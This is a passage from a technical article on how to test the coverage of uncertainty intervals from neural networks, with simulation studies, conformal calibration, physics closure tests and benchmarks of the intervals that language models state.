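BS = (1/N) Σ (PICF(xᵢ) − (1 − α))²

Suppose PICF is 0.94 for 80% of inputs and 0.74 for the other 20%. Average coverage is then exactly 90%, but the Brier score is 0.0064, which corresponds to a typical deviation of √0.0064, or eight percentage points.

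The Brier score needs to be read together with interval width. At a nominal level of 90%, infinitely wide intervals have a Brier score of only 0.01, since coverage can exceed 90% by at most ten points. PICF also averages over fitted rules, so a value of 0.80 could mean 60% coverage in half of the runs and 100% in the other half. The textbook interval for a straight line has a PICF of exactly 0.80 at every input, although its scores in single runs vary widely.

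### How the bootstrap and dropout divide the uncertainty

Sluijterman and colleagues used this design to compare two methods. Their bootstrap ensemble consists of 50 networks, each trained on cases drawn with replacement from the training set. The method uses the variance of the 50 predictions to estimate model uncertainty. This is the variance of a single network rather than of the ensemble's average, so the confidence intervals are often too wide. To estimate the noise, the method subtracts the model variance from the squared error for each case in a separate validation set and replaces negative results with zero. It then averages the results into one noise variance for all inputs.

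Because of this subtraction, an error in estimating model uncertainty largely cancels out in the prediction interval. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.20 and the ensemble's error has a standard deviation of 0.04. If the bootstrap estimates the ensemble's figure as 0.08, its noise estimate falls to 0.19. The 80% prediction intervals then cover 81% of outcomes, but the 80% confidence intervals contain the true function 99% of the time. If the bootstrap estimates 0.02 instead, the prediction intervals still cover 80% of outcomes, but the confidence intervals contain the true function only 48% of the time.

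The other method, concrete dropout, uses one network that outputs a value and a noise variance, and it learns during training how often to switch units off. The spread over 100 passes measures model uncertainty. The average of the predicted variances measures the noise, so the noise estimate can differ between inputs. Both methods used small networks, with hidden layers of 40, 30 and 20 units, and both assume normal noise.

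### Four simulated comparisons

The simplest comparison used the true function (2x − 1)³, with x spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 and constant noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each run had 1,000 training cases and 1,000 test cases. In all 100 runs, both methods had coverage scores close to the nominal levels of 80% and 90%, and their prediction intervals were about right at most inputs.

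Their confidence intervals were much worse. At some inputs they contained the true function in every run, and at others almost never. The noise was so much larger than the model uncertainty that errors in the model uncertainty barely changed the prediction intervals. Poor confidence intervals therefore matter little to a user who needs only prediction intervals, but they do matter to a physicist who wants to know f itself, or to anyone who uses model uncertainty as a warning that an input is unfamiliar.

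In the next comparison, the noise standard deviation was 0.1 + x², rising from 0.1 in the middle of the range to 0.35 at the ends. The bootstrap's 90% intervals had coverage scores at least as good as dropout's in most runs, and their average coverage was slightly closer to 0.90. But the bootstrap's Brier score was 0.011, which means a typical deviation of about 10 percentage points from 90% coverage, while dropout's was 0.0011, or about 3 points.

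Nearly all of the bootstrap's Brier score comes from its assumption of constant noise. The noise variance averaged over x corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.198, which gives 90% intervals of ±0.33. Even with a perfect estimate of f, such intervals cover 99.9% of outcomes in the middle of the input range, 65% at the ends and 90.3% on average, with a Brier score of 0.012. Overcoverage in the middle offsets undercoverage at the ends, whereas errors in noise and model uncertainty do not offset each other here. Coverage is about 72% in the outer fifth of the input range, which a tester could easily distinguish from 90% with 200 test cases from a single dataset, without needing 100 datasets.

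For the third comparison, Sluijterman and colleagues made the noise constant again but drew few inputs between −0.2 and 0.1. On one dataset, the 80% prediction intervals had coverage of 0.75 for the bootstrap and 0.83 for dropout. Dropout was therefore closer to the nominal level, and it also had the better log-likelihood, 0.14 against 0.12. But the bootstrap's confidence intervals widened where data were scarce, while dropout's narrowed there and widened where data were plentiful.

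Both scores are still good estimates of average coverage. With 1,000 test cases, the Wilson intervals are 0.72 to 0.78 for the bootstrap and 0.81 to 0.85 for dropout, so dropout's average coverage was closer to 80%. The scores barely reflect coverage in the gap because few test cases fall there. If 2% of them did, a complete failure in the gap would lower the score by less than two percentage points. Over 100 datasets, both methods had reasonable scores every time, although dropout's confidence intervals in the gap were consistently poor. Both methods' predictions were also substantially biased there, or wrong in the same direction on average, and neither method accounts for this bias.

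Sluijterman and colleagues suspect that the values inside the network are close to zero around x = 0, which would leave dropout little to vary. They did not test this explanation, and they note that it ignores the network's bias terms.

The last comparison uses simulated data based on the Boston housing data. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, was fitted to the real prices, and its predictions served as the true function. A second forest, fitted to the squared errors of the first, provided the noise variance. Each simulated dataset combined the 506 real sets of inputs with newly drawn prices and was split into 366 cases for training, 40 for validation and 100 for testing.

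| Boston simulation, 80% intervals | Bootstrap | Concrete dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage score | slightly above 0.80 | slightly below 0.80 |
| Brier score, prediction intervals | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| Mean width, prediction intervals | 14.2 | 8.3 |
| Brier score, confidence intervals | 0.147 | 0.150 |
| Mean width, confidence intervals | 4.92 | 3.04 |

Most coverage scores were close to 0.80, yet coverage was too high or too low at almost every input, typically by 16 to 18 percentage points. Infinitely wide 80% intervals would have had a Brier score of 0.04, not much worse than either method's prediction intervals and far better than their confidence intervals.

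Both methods' confidence intervals contained the true function too rarely, so they understated the error in the predicted prices. In the prediction intervals, the noise estimates masked much of this problem. The mean widths imply a typical estimated noise standard deviation of roughly 5 for the bootstrap and 3 for dropout, although both methods learned from the same simulated prices. The difference is probably due partly to the bootstrap's use of one noise level for all houses, which the few houses with very uncertain prices can raise. Both noise estimates were compatible with a coverage score near 0.80.

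Model uncertainty is not always absorbed in this way. In *Calibration Prediction Interval for Non-parametric Regression and Neural Networks*, Wu and Politis (2025) simulated intervals based only on the outcome's estimated mean and variance, with no allowance for errors in those estimates. The intervals covered too few outcomes even when the noise was normal and the sample was large. To correct this, they train one network for each of many fixed values to estimate the probability that the outcome lies below that value, then choose endpoints far enough apart to allow for errors in the estimates.

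### Redrawing only the calibration set

The beta law holds for any frozen network, so researchers can study how the calibration set affects split conformal prediction without retraining. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, tested this on real images of colon tissue. They trained a classifier on 10,000 images to recognise nine tissue types and divided the remaining images into two parts. They drew many separate calibration sets of 10 to 200 images from one part and used the other to measure the coverage of each resulting rule. The classifier returns a set of possible labels instead of an interval, but the law is the same because it depends only on the ranks of the calibration errors.

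With ten calibration images and a 90% target, 19% of the calibration sets led to coverage below 85%, close to the 19.7% that the beta law predicts. The largest of the ten calibration errors sets the threshold, so coverage is below 85% only if all ten errors fall below the 85th percentile of the population's errors. The probability of that is 0.85¹⁰ = 0.197.

Under the law, coverage falls below 85% for 11% of calibration sets of 50 images and 1.5% of sets of 200. Kladny and colleagues report that the shortfall disappears only at 200 images, though under the law it is still possible at that size, but rare.

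They argue that the usual guarantee misleads hospitals, which calibrate once and then use the same rule for many patients. They also think a guarantee for that single rule is useful only with a very large calibration set. That seems too pessimistic, since the formula they quote from Vovk guarantees at least 86% coverage with 95% confidence from 200 images, which may be enough for some purposes.

Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues confirmed the beta law in simulations about surrogate models, which are fast approximations that engineers use in place of slow physical simulations. Instead of training a surrogate, they drew errors directly from a normal distribution and took absolute values. They calculated each rule's coverage exactly from that distribution, so they needed no test set. The agreement with the law therefore confirms the algebra and the computer code but is not evidence about real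 surrogates.

The simulations are more useful for showing the drawback of the correction for a single rule. With 100 calibration cases, about 46% of the uncorrected rules had less than 90% coverage. Using the higher rank reduces that share to 2.4%, but it also raises average coverage from 90% to 95%, so most users get wider intervals than they need.

The results of such experiments depend on whether the averaging comes before or after the comparison with the target. *pintervals* (2026), which describes a software package for prediction intervals, draws new calibration and test sets 1,000 times, measures the absolute difference between coverage and the 90% target each time, and averages these differences. Like the coverage gap, this average stays above zero even if the true coverage is always 90%, and more repetitions do not reduce it. Sluijterman and colleagues average coverage over runs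 before comparing it with the target, so chance deviations shrink with more runs.

### Closure tests in particle physics

Physicists have redrawn whole datasets to test neural networks that estimate parton distribution functions, which describe how the proton's momentum is divided among its quarks and gluons. Physicists can't measure these functions directly, so they infer them from thousands of particle-collision measurements. The NNPDF collaboration trains about 100 networks, each on a copy of the measurements with extra random noise, and uses the spread of their estimates as the uncertainty.

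In a closure test, physicists choose a known set of distributions as the truth, generate artificial measurements from it, and run their normal fitting procedure without using that knowledge. According to *Global analyses of helicity-dependent parton distribution functions* (2026), the truth should lie within the 68% interval in 68% of repeated tests. This criterion concerns coverage of the true function, so it corresponds to CICF, not PICF. Haußmann and colleagues point out that repeating the test on many synthetic datasets lets physicists test such long-run properties when only one real dataset exists. *The Path to Proton Structure at One-Percent Accuracy* (2021) reports that earlier work approximated one of the main measures from a single closure test, and instead uses several fits to different artificial data.

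Barontini, Costantini and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the faithfulness of PDF uncertainties in the presence of inconsistent data*, generated 25 artificial datasets and trained 100 networks on each. To see what happens if experimenters understate their errors, they also generated data with the full errors but gave the fitting procedure smaller values for the errors that shift many measurements together, such as a mistake in the beam intensity. They did this separately for three types of measurement. The table shows how often the truth lay within the 68% intervals.

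| Measurements with understated errors | Errors stated correctly | Shared errors stated at 33–40% of true size | Shared errors ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron–proton and positron–proton scattering (860 of 2,576) | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Production of lepton pairs (48 of 3,772) | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Jets of particles (171 of 3,793) | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

These figures have uncertainties of 0.02 to 0.04. When the fit used the correct errors, the intervals were slightly too wide. When it assumed only 33% to 40% of the true shared errors, coverage stayed close to 68%. In the scattering data, the spread of the networks hardly shrank, even though the measurements appeared more precise than they were. Coverage fell sharply only when the fit ignored the shared errors altogether.

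A problem that affects few measurements can still do a lot of damage. The jets made up less than 5% of the data in the fit, but they largely determine the gluon distribution in one region. When the fit ignored their shared errors, some predictions for top-quark pair production missed the truth by more than five times the stated uncertainty. Barontini and colleagues stress that a real analysis cannot calculate these measures, because it has only one draw of the data and no known truth. They propose instead refitting the data with as much weight on a suspicious dataset as on all the others together, then checking whether that dataset still fits badly or makes the fit to another one worse.

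*A Stress Test of Global PDF Fits* (2024) applied a closure test to the MSHT fit, which uses polynomials instead of neural networks. The fit's deviations from the truth were very close to its stated uncertainties. A tolerance of T² = 10, also considered in the paper, would make the intervals about 3.2 (√10) times as wide, and they would fail the test because they were much too wide. But the artificial measurements in this test agree with one another apart from known noise, while real experiments sometimes conflict. Intervals that look too wide in a closure test may therefore be reasonable for real data.

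Closure tests can also leave out errors in the theory. *A Determination of α_s(m_Z) at aN³LO_QCD ⊗ NLO_QED Accuracy* (2025), which estimates the strength of the strong nuclear force, notes that its artificial data match the theoretical predictions exactly. The data therefore contain no error from the terms physicists leave out of their calculations, so the test cannot show whether the intervals allow for that error.

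### How far a simulated result carries

The comparison with a gap in the inputs shows that a better coverage score does not guarantee better estimates of model uncertainty, since one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. It does not establish which method a laboratory should use, because dropout did better when the noise varied, the bootstrap did better in the gap, and neither did well on the Boston simulation.

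The choice of simulator can favour one method. Sluijterman and colleagues used normal noise throughout, which suits both of their methods, and they acknowledge that other distributions might give different results. Three of their four simulations have only one input. The Boston simulation is more realistic, but it probably understates the real noise, because it estimates the noise from a random forest's errors on its training data, which are usually smaller than its errors on new data. The forest's predictions, which serve as the simulated truth, also jump between similar houses wherever a tree splits the data, so they may be harder for a smooth network to learn than real prices.

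As an alternative, Sluijterman and colleagues suggest dividing a very large real dataset into one test set and 100 separate training sets. The 515,345 songs in the standard benchmark would provide 100 training sets of 5,000 songs and leave 15,345 for testing. This avoids simulating data from an invented distribution and would show how much average coverage varies between training sets. However, each song has only one release year, so the share of the 100 intervals that contain that year is not pointwise coverage, which requires many outcomes at the same input.

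Experimenters with less data can resample it. *Discriminative versus Generative Approaches to Simulation-based Inference* (2025) draws 100 datasets with replacement from each of 45 evaluation sets to measure the coverage of networks that estimate the strength of a particle signal. The 45 sets come from five separate portions of the data, so the 4,500 resampled datasets provide much less evidence than 4,500 new ones would.

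Available computing power limits all experiments that retrain networks. The bootstrap required training 5,000 networks for each of the four comparisons, and each row of the closure tests required 2,500 for every assumed size of the errors. This is feasible for small networks but not for very large ones. Redrawing only the calibration set takes much less computation and is sufficient for split conformal prediction.

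Retraining can change coverage substantially for methods without a calibration step. *A recursive Bayesian neural network for constitutive modeling of sands* (2025) reports results for five retrained versions of a network that predicts how sand deforms under load. On simulated tests with steadily increasing load, coverage of their 95% intervals ranged from 0.68 to 1.00, with a median of 0.90. Pooling the five versions raised coverage to 0.99 because the pooled intervals also include the disagreement between versions. On simulated tests with repeated loading, coverage for the single versions ranged only from 0.95 to 0.99, so the effect of retraining on one problem is a poor guide to its effect on another.

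## Comparisons on real held-out data

Researchers who compare methods on real data don't have to invent the noise, as they would in a simulation, but they don't know the true function and usually have only one outcome per input. They can therefore do little more than score the intervals against held-out outcomes. They usually report other scores as well as coverage, and which method wins often depends on the scores they choose.

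### The interval score

The interval score, which Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, charges every interval for its width and adds a penalty when the outcome falls outside. For an interval from l to u with nominal level 1 − α and an outcome y, it is

S = (u − l) + (2/α) × max(l − y, 0) + (2/α) × max(y − u, 0)

Lower scores are better. At the 90% level, an interval's score is its width in MPa, plus 20 points for each MPa by which the outcome falls outside it. An interval from 45 to 65 MPa scores 20 if the measured strength is 60 MPa, and 20 + 20 × 2 = 60 if it is 67 MPa. In the earlier table of ten concrete batches, the mean width was 14.4 MPa and two outcomes fell outside their intervals by 2 MPa each, so the mean score is 14.4 + 80/10 = 22.4. Widening every interval by 2 MPa at each end, as before, lowers the mean score to 18.4. Widening them by 3 MPa at each end instead gives 20.4.

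The score is proper, which means that forecasters get the lowest expected score by reporting the interval they believe. Suppose a forecaster raises the upper end by a small amount d. This adds d to the width in every case and reduces the penalty by 20d whenever the outcome lies above the interval. The change therefore lowers the expected score if the forecaster thinks the outcome will lie above the interval more than one time in 20. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so the expected score is lowest when the two ends are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the distribution the forecaster believes.

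Accurate predictions also improve the interval score, so a good score doesn't imply correct coverage. Suppose one network has normal errors with a standard deviation of 4 MPa, but its 90% intervals are too narrow and cover only 80% of outcomes. Its expected score is 17.8. A less accurate network, with a standard deviation of 5 MPa and exactly 90% coverage, has a worse expected score of 20.6. Someone who needs 90% coverage can't use the first network without recalibrating it, which would also improve its score to 16.5.

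The score is in the units of the outcome, so the largest quantities dominate when scores are averaged over quantities of very different sizes. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) avoids this by taking logarithms of the outcome and of both ends of the interval. An interval from 80 to 125 with an outcome of 150 then scores ln(125/80) + 20 × ln(150/125) = 4.1, and it would score the same if all three numbers were a thousand times larger.

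### How to game coverage and width

The coverage width-based criterion described earlier equals the mean width once coverage reaches the nominal level. It does not depend on which cases the intervals miss or by how much, so a method can improve its result by using narrow intervals that miss the hardest cases.

Suppose errors have a standard deviation of 4 MPa on 95% of batches and 20 MPa on the other 5%, which come from an erratic supplier. The network can distinguish the two kinds of batch, so it can produce intervals with 90% coverage on each. It can also reach 90% coverage overall by giving the erratic batches zero-width intervals and widening the intervals for the rest.

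| | Honest intervals | Gamed intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Width for ordinary batches (MPa) | 13.2 | 15.5 |
| Width for erratic batches (MPa) | 65.8 | 0 |
| Average coverage | 90% | 90% |
| Mean width (MPa) | 15.8 | 14.7 |
| Mean interval score | 19.8 | 32.2 |

The criterion ranks the gamed intervals higher, even though they never contain the strength of an erratic batch. The common practice of discarding methods with inadequate coverage and ranking the rest by mean width does the same. The interval score ranks the gamed intervals lower because it penalizes each miss in proportion to its size, and the misses on erratic batches are large.

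### Log-likelihood and scaled errors

Log-likelihood is also a proper score, but it judges the whole predicted distribution. In the simulation described at the start, it slightly preferred 68% intervals that covered 57% of outcomes to others that covered 67%. The formula for normal predictions shows how this can happen. If the errors have mean b and standard deviation σ, and the network states a standard deviation s, the expected log-likelihood is

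−½ ln(2π) − ln s − (σ² + b²)/(2s²)

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation σ of 5 MPa. One network has no bias but predicts a standard deviation of only 4 MPa, which gives an average log-likelihood of −3.086. Another predicts 2 MPa too high for every batch, but includes this bias in its predicted standard deviation of √(25 + 4) ≈ 5.4 MPa, which gives −3.102. The first network has the better score because a bias of 2 MPa lowers the log-likelihood slightly more than understating the noise by a fifth. However, the first network's 68% intervals cover 57% of outcomes, while the second network's cover 68%.

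Variance-based checks test the stated uncertainties more directly. The tester divides each error by its stated standard deviation, squares the results and averages them. The average should be about 1, and an average of 4 means that errors are typically twice as large as stated. A cruder version compares the average squared error with the average stated variance, ignoring which uncertainty belongs to which error.

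Pernot shows the difference by randomly shuffling correct uncertainties among 5,000 artificial cases. The cruder ratio was still 0.98, but the variance of the scaled errors rose to 53.8 because some large errors now had tiny stated uncertainties. As in the earlier example, both checks can also pass when every case gets the same uncertainty although the real noise varies. Pernot also advises against judging uncertainties by their correlation with the size of the errors, since a very uncertain prediction can be almost right by luck.

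### Four families of methods on ten datasets

Dewolf and colleagues applied Bayesian methods, ensembles, direct interval estimation and conformal prediction to the same ten datasets. Their comparison is still informative for that reason, but it dates from 2021 and used networks with a single hidden layer of 64 units, so it is not a guide to today's best models. The datasets range in size from 135 records of traffic in São Paulo to 52,397 blog posts, and include data on concrete strength, ship propulsion, power plant output, crime rates and school achievement.

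The average coverage of nominal 90% intervals ranged from 31% to almost 100% before any conformal step, depending on the method and dataset, and from 86% to 91% afterward. The table gives coverage for two of the datasets, with mean interval width in brackets, measured in standard deviations of the outcome.

| Method | Concrete, as trained | Concrete, conformal | School achievement, as trained | School achievement, conformal |
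|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, model uncertainty only | 58.0% (0.53) | 89.7% (1.35) | 30.9% (0.75) | 90.5% (3.10) |
| Dropout with a noise estimate | 94.2% (1.21) | 90.1% (1.28) | 88.4% (2.87) | 90.4% (3.05) |
| Ensemble of five networks | 92.8% (1.19) | 89.3% (1.32) | 90.1% (2.96) | 90.2% (3.03) |
| Quantile regression | 91.4% (1.21) | 89.9% (1.32) | 83.8% (2.65) | 90.4% (3.10) |
| Gaussian process | 88.7% (1.01) | 90.0% (1.23) | 89.9% (2.93) | 90.2% (3.01) |

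The Gaussian process is a Bayesian method that predicts from similar training cases and is not a neural network. Plain dropout did worst because the spread of its predictions across passes doesn't include the noise in the data. On the ship propulsion data, which have almost no noise, plain dropout's intervals covered 96% of the held-out values.

On the concrete data, the conformal step widened the intervals even for methods that had already covered more than 90%. Calibration used half of the training cases, so the networks predicted less accurately. Losing those cases mattered less with the 9,568 power plant records, where the ensemble's coverage fell from 94% to 90% and its mean width fell from 0.82 to 0.73. Across the study, training on three quarters of the training portion and calibrating on the rest narrowed the intervals by 7% on average without a significant change in coverage. Calibrating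 on the same cases used for training sharply lowered coverage for some models.

Coverage varies between splits about as much as theory predicts for conformal methods. Each split of the traffic data leaves 54 cases for calibration and 27 for testing, so the expected standard deviation is about 7 percentage points, and the observed values were between 5.6 and 8.2. The one clear exception is the conformal Gaussian process on the ship propulsion data, which averaged 85.9% coverage over 50 splits. Random splitting makes the cases exchangeable, and chance can't explain such a shortfall with thousands of calibration cases, so the cause is probably a numerical problem or a coding error.

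Theory already fixes the average coverage of conformal methods, so the useful result is their width. A random forest had the narrowest conformal intervals on five of the ten datasets, quantile regression on two, and three other methods on one each. On the school achievement data, the choice of method hardly mattered. The conformal intervals there were only 4% to 7% narrower than a range that uses none of the inputs and runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the outcomes, which would be 3.24 standard deviations wide. On the power plant data they were about 80% narrower than such a range, although the coverage scores for the two datasets were practically the same.

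Methods that assume normal noise did badly on two very skewed datasets of comment counts for Facebook and blog posts. The ensemble and the dropout method with a noise estimate had about 96% coverage on these datasets, but their intervals were roughly a hundred times as wide as those of other methods.

Dewolf and colleagues measured only average coverage. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (Dewolf, 2024) analyses coverage within subsets of the data using pivotal quantities, whose distribution is the same in every subset. If the stated uncertainties are proportional to the real noise, an error divided by its stated uncertainty is pivotal, and conformal intervals scaled by those uncertainties have the same coverage at every noise level.

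Suppose the true noise is 4 MPa for ordinary mixes and 8 MPa for high-strength mixes, which make up a fifth of all batches. After calibration to 90% coverage overall, a network that predicts noise of 4 and 8 MPa, or 2 and 4, covers 90% of each kind. One that predicts 4 and 6 covers about 92% of ordinary mixes and 81% of high-strength ones.

### Heavy tails and the two-sigma rule

Many models output a standard deviation, and users form a 95% interval by going about two standard deviations either side of the prediction. This two-sigma rule comes from the normal distribution, but Pernot (2024) argues that it works for a much wider class of errors. His 33 datasets of material properties contain predictions from random forests, not neural networks, with uncertainties that the developers had adjusted after training. He validated 18 of the datasets, rejected five and called ten untestable.

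In most of these datasets, the scaled errors have heavy tails, so extreme values are more common than under a normal distribution. Student's t distribution fitted them very well in all but two cases. A small value of its parameter ν gives heavy tails, and a very large value gives a nearly normal distribution. The fitted values of ν ranged from 1 to 1,743.

With heavy tails, a few very large errors account for much of the variance, so most errors are small compared with the standard deviation. Narrow intervals therefore cover more than they would with normal errors of the same standard deviation, and very wide intervals cover less. Coverage is about the same in both cases when the interval's half-width is near two standard deviations, as the figures for ν = 4 show.

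| Interval | Coverage, normal errors | Coverage, heavy tails (ν = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| ±1 standard deviation | 68.3% | 77.0% |
| ±1.96 standard deviations | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| ±3 standard deviations | 99.7% | 98.7% |

For any ν above 3, the coverage of ±1.96 standard deviations differs from 95% by at most half a percentage point. Stated uncertainties that pass at 95% can therefore still fail at one standard deviation. In all 33 of Pernot's datasets, coverage at one standard deviation was above the target of about two thirds. For 99.7% intervals, coverage is too low instead, and with ν = 4 there are about five times as many misses as there should be. Pernot therefore recommends his check only for the 95% level.

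"Untestable" applies to the stated standard deviations. In those ten datasets the tails are so heavy that ±1.96 correct standard deviations need not cover 95% of outcomes, so coverage doesn't show whether the standard deviations are right. Most users need to know the coverage of the intervals, which can still be measured with the usual binomial margin.

The coverage check could test more datasets than the average squared scaled error, which a few extreme errors can dominate. The squared-error check validated 13 datasets, rejected four and could not test 16. The two checks agreed on 13 of the 17 datasets that both could test.

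Pernot also sorted the cases in each of the 18 validated datasets by stated uncertainty and divided them into 20 equal bins. Very few of the 360 bins failed. The worst dataset had four failures, apparently because uncertainties between 0.2 and 0.3 were too small, and in another dataset the largest uncertainties seemed too small. This is a good result, but the developers had adjusted the uncertainties to remove this kind of trend. Also, binning by uncertainty tests only consistency, not adaptivity.

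### Blood pressure from pulse signals

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning*, Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) compared uncertainty quantification methods on networks that estimate blood pressure from ten seconds of a pulse signal, recorded by a sensor that shines light into the skin. The data come from surgical patients. In one version of the test, the same patients appear in the training, calibration and test sets, and in the other each set has different patients.

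They report coverage as a fraction of the nominal level, so 1 is ideal. The table shows their results for systolic pressure converted back to ordinary coverage, for intervals with a nominal level of 68.3%. AlexNet is the simpler of the two networks.

| Network and type of interval | Known patients, before and after conformal step | New patients, before and after conformal step |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, predicted variance | 65.5% → 68.4% | 68.1% → 62.6% |
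| AlexNet, quantile regression | 65.1% → 67.9% | 66.2% → 60.8% |
| ResNet, predicted variance | 65.5% → 68.3% | 64.9% → 58.9% |
| ResNet, quantile regression | 65.2% → 67.0% | 64.9% → 60.8% |

The conformal step worked as intended for known patients but worsened coverage for new patients in all four cases. At a nominal level of 95.4%, however, the conformal intervals for new patients had about 95% coverage. Bench and colleagues suggest that the calibration and test patients were not similar enough, and draw no firm conclusion about which method is best for new patients.

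Chance may explain much of the drop. The 16,200 calibration signals come from only 45 patients, 360 from each. If the intraclass correlation were 0.3, which is only a guess, they would carry about as much information as 150 independent signals. Coverage would then have a standard deviation of about four percentage points, including the variation from the 144 test patients, compared with observed shortfalls of six to nine. The methods all used the same patients, so the four shortfalls are not independent evidence.

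For known patients, the best method depended on the measure. ResNet with dropout had the smallest average error, 8.4 mmHg, and the best score for its whole predicted distribution, but its 68.3% intervals covered 74% of the true values. For new patients, every method had an average error between 12.3 and 12.9 mmHg, compared with 14.9 mmHg for always predicting the median of the training data. Networks only slightly more accurate than this constant guess therefore produced 95.4% intervals with nearly perfect coverage.

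### Intervals that language models state

A language model can state an interval in words when asked. The model and the prompt together are then a fitted rule, so the tester can count hits as usual. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a benchmark that asks for rough estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The correct answer is a power of ten, in this case 10¹³. Qin and Andriushchenko asked 11 models to forecast numbers in the news, such as the silver supply deficit for 2025, and let them search older articles.

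In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models for population statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious. *CausalDS* (2026) tests agents that analyse data and estimate causal effects, so its intervals are confidence intervals, not prediction intervals.

| Task | Nominal level | Observed coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Orders of magnitude (2025) | 99% | about 65% on average |
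| Numbers in future news (2026) | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1% |
| Population statistics (2026) | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| Causal effects (2026) | 95% | 46% for GPT-6 Astra |

These shortfalls are far too large to be due to chance. With 1,000 forecasting questions, the binomial margin for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is only about 2.5 percentage points. In *CausalDS*, 72% of the intervals that missed were centred in roughly the right place but too narrow.

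The FermiEval results are for small models that are now old. GPT-4o-mini covered 63% of answers when asked for 90% intervals, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%, so the requested level made almost no difference. Epstein and colleagues propose that a model bases its interval on only part of its own distribution, as if that part were the whole, so coverage levels off at the share that part contains. The plateau fits this account, but it would also appear if the models simply ignored the percentage in the prompt. Three more recent models tested by Qin and Andriushchenko did widen their intervals when asked for a higher level, but not by enough, and the shortfall in coverage grew as the level rose.

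The wording of the prompt also matters. When the prompt for news forecasts didn't specify 90%, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68% and its mean logarithmic interval score worsened from 7.3 to 11.4. Hobor and colleagues asked for "a 95% confidence interval" around a percentage. Some models may have given the narrow sampling error of a large survey instead of their own uncertainty about the answer, which could explain part of their extremely low coverage.

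More reasoning effort had mixed effects on coverage. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals covered 65% of news outcomes at low effort and 73% at high effort, but GPT-5.1's coverage did not improve. For the population statistics, Hobor and colleagues found no significant overall effect of effort on coverage. Larger models did better there than smaller ones from the same developer, with Claude Opus 4.5's intervals covering 43% of the statistics and those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 covering 9.5%.

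Most models' intervals covered more than 80% of news outcomes between 1 and 10, but fewer than 65% of those above 100,000. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models handle large quantities badly. Part of this pattern may come from grouping the questions by their outcomes, which lowers coverage in the extreme groups even for perfect intervals.

Conformal calibration also improves average coverage on real data. On FermiEval it brought coverage close to the nominal level for all the models, and at 99% it reduced the mean interval score from 293 to 119. Hobor and colleagues multiplied each stated width by a factor they calculated from 30% of the questions, separately for each model, effort level and dataset. This brought coverage close to 95% in most cases. However, they had at most 30 questions for each calibration, and with 30 the 95% threshold is the largest error, so one error sets the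 width of all the intervals. Refusals left some groups with fewer than 19 questions, too few for a finite 95% interval with a conformal guarantee.

### From a ranking to a new application

The ten datasets of Dewolf and colleagues are not a random sample of the problems somemight use a neural network for, so there is no margin of error for how a method will rank on an eleventh. Even if they were a random sample, the random forest's five wins out of ten would be compatible with it winning on anywhere from 24% to 76% of problems. Developers who test their own method also usually choose the datasets. Wu and Politis, for example, support their method with simulations and two real datasets.

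The same model's coverage can differ greatly between tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 covered up to 73% of news outcomes with 90% intervals, but only 43% of population statistics with 95% intervals. In the news forecasts, GPT-5.4 covered seven more outcomes per 1,000 questions than GPT-5.1. That difference is well within chance, so the coverage ranking alone gives almost no basis for choosing between them, and GPT-5.1 had the better interval score.

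The reasons behind the results are more useful than the ranking for choosing a method. If a method ignores data noise, its intervals will contain too few of the outcomes where noise is large, and one that assumes normal errors may give enormous intervals for very skewed outcomes. A laboratory can check which of these conditions hold for its own batches and rule out some methods before training anything. It can then compare the rest on its own data by interval score, and measure the coverage of the best one on batches not used to choose it.

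## Coverage when conditions change

A coverage score estimates a rule's coverage over the population that supplied the test cases. If a rule scores 0.90 on last year's concrete batches, the score's margin of error applies only to that year's batches. Coverage for batches made with a new supplier's cement could be anything from 0% to 100%, and testing more of the old batches would not narrow the range. To narrow it, the laboratory has to measure some new batches or make an assumption about how much they resemble the old ones.

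### How far coverage can move

Suppose 80% of next year's batches are of a familiar kind, and the rule still covers 90% of them. The other 20% are new, and the rule covers only half of them. Overall coverage is then

0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.82

The laboratory would not know the 50% in advance. If it knew only the share of new batches, it could still conclude that coverage lies between 72% and 92%, because the rule could cover anywhere from none to all of the new batches.

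A more general bound uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two populations give to the same event. For a fixed rule, "the measured strength lies inside the interval" is one such event. If P is the old population and Q the new one, coverage therefore satisfies

|coverage under Q − coverage under P| ≤ TV(P, Q)

*Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) uses this argument to extend a coverage guarantee from one population to a similar one. In the example, the populations differ only in the new fifth, so the distance between them is at most 0.2 and coverage is at least 70%.

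The change in coverage can come close to the bound. If the standard deviation of normally distributed errors grows from 5 MPa to 6 MPa, the distance between the two error distributions is 0.088. Intervals of ±8.2 MPa then cover 83% of outcomes instead of 90%, a drop of 0.07.

The distance is rarely known because it depends on outcomes as well as inputs, so estimating it requires measured strengths from the new population. Even with those, nobody can estimate it without further assumptions, because two samples of continuous data share no exact values. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) shows that it is enough to compare the distributions of the model's errors. The distance between these is never larger than the one between the full data distributions, and it can be much smaller if the change affects only inputs that the model ignores. But a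 tester who has enough new errors to estimate it could instead count how many of the new measured strengths fall inside their intervals.

### Changes in inputs and changes in outcomes

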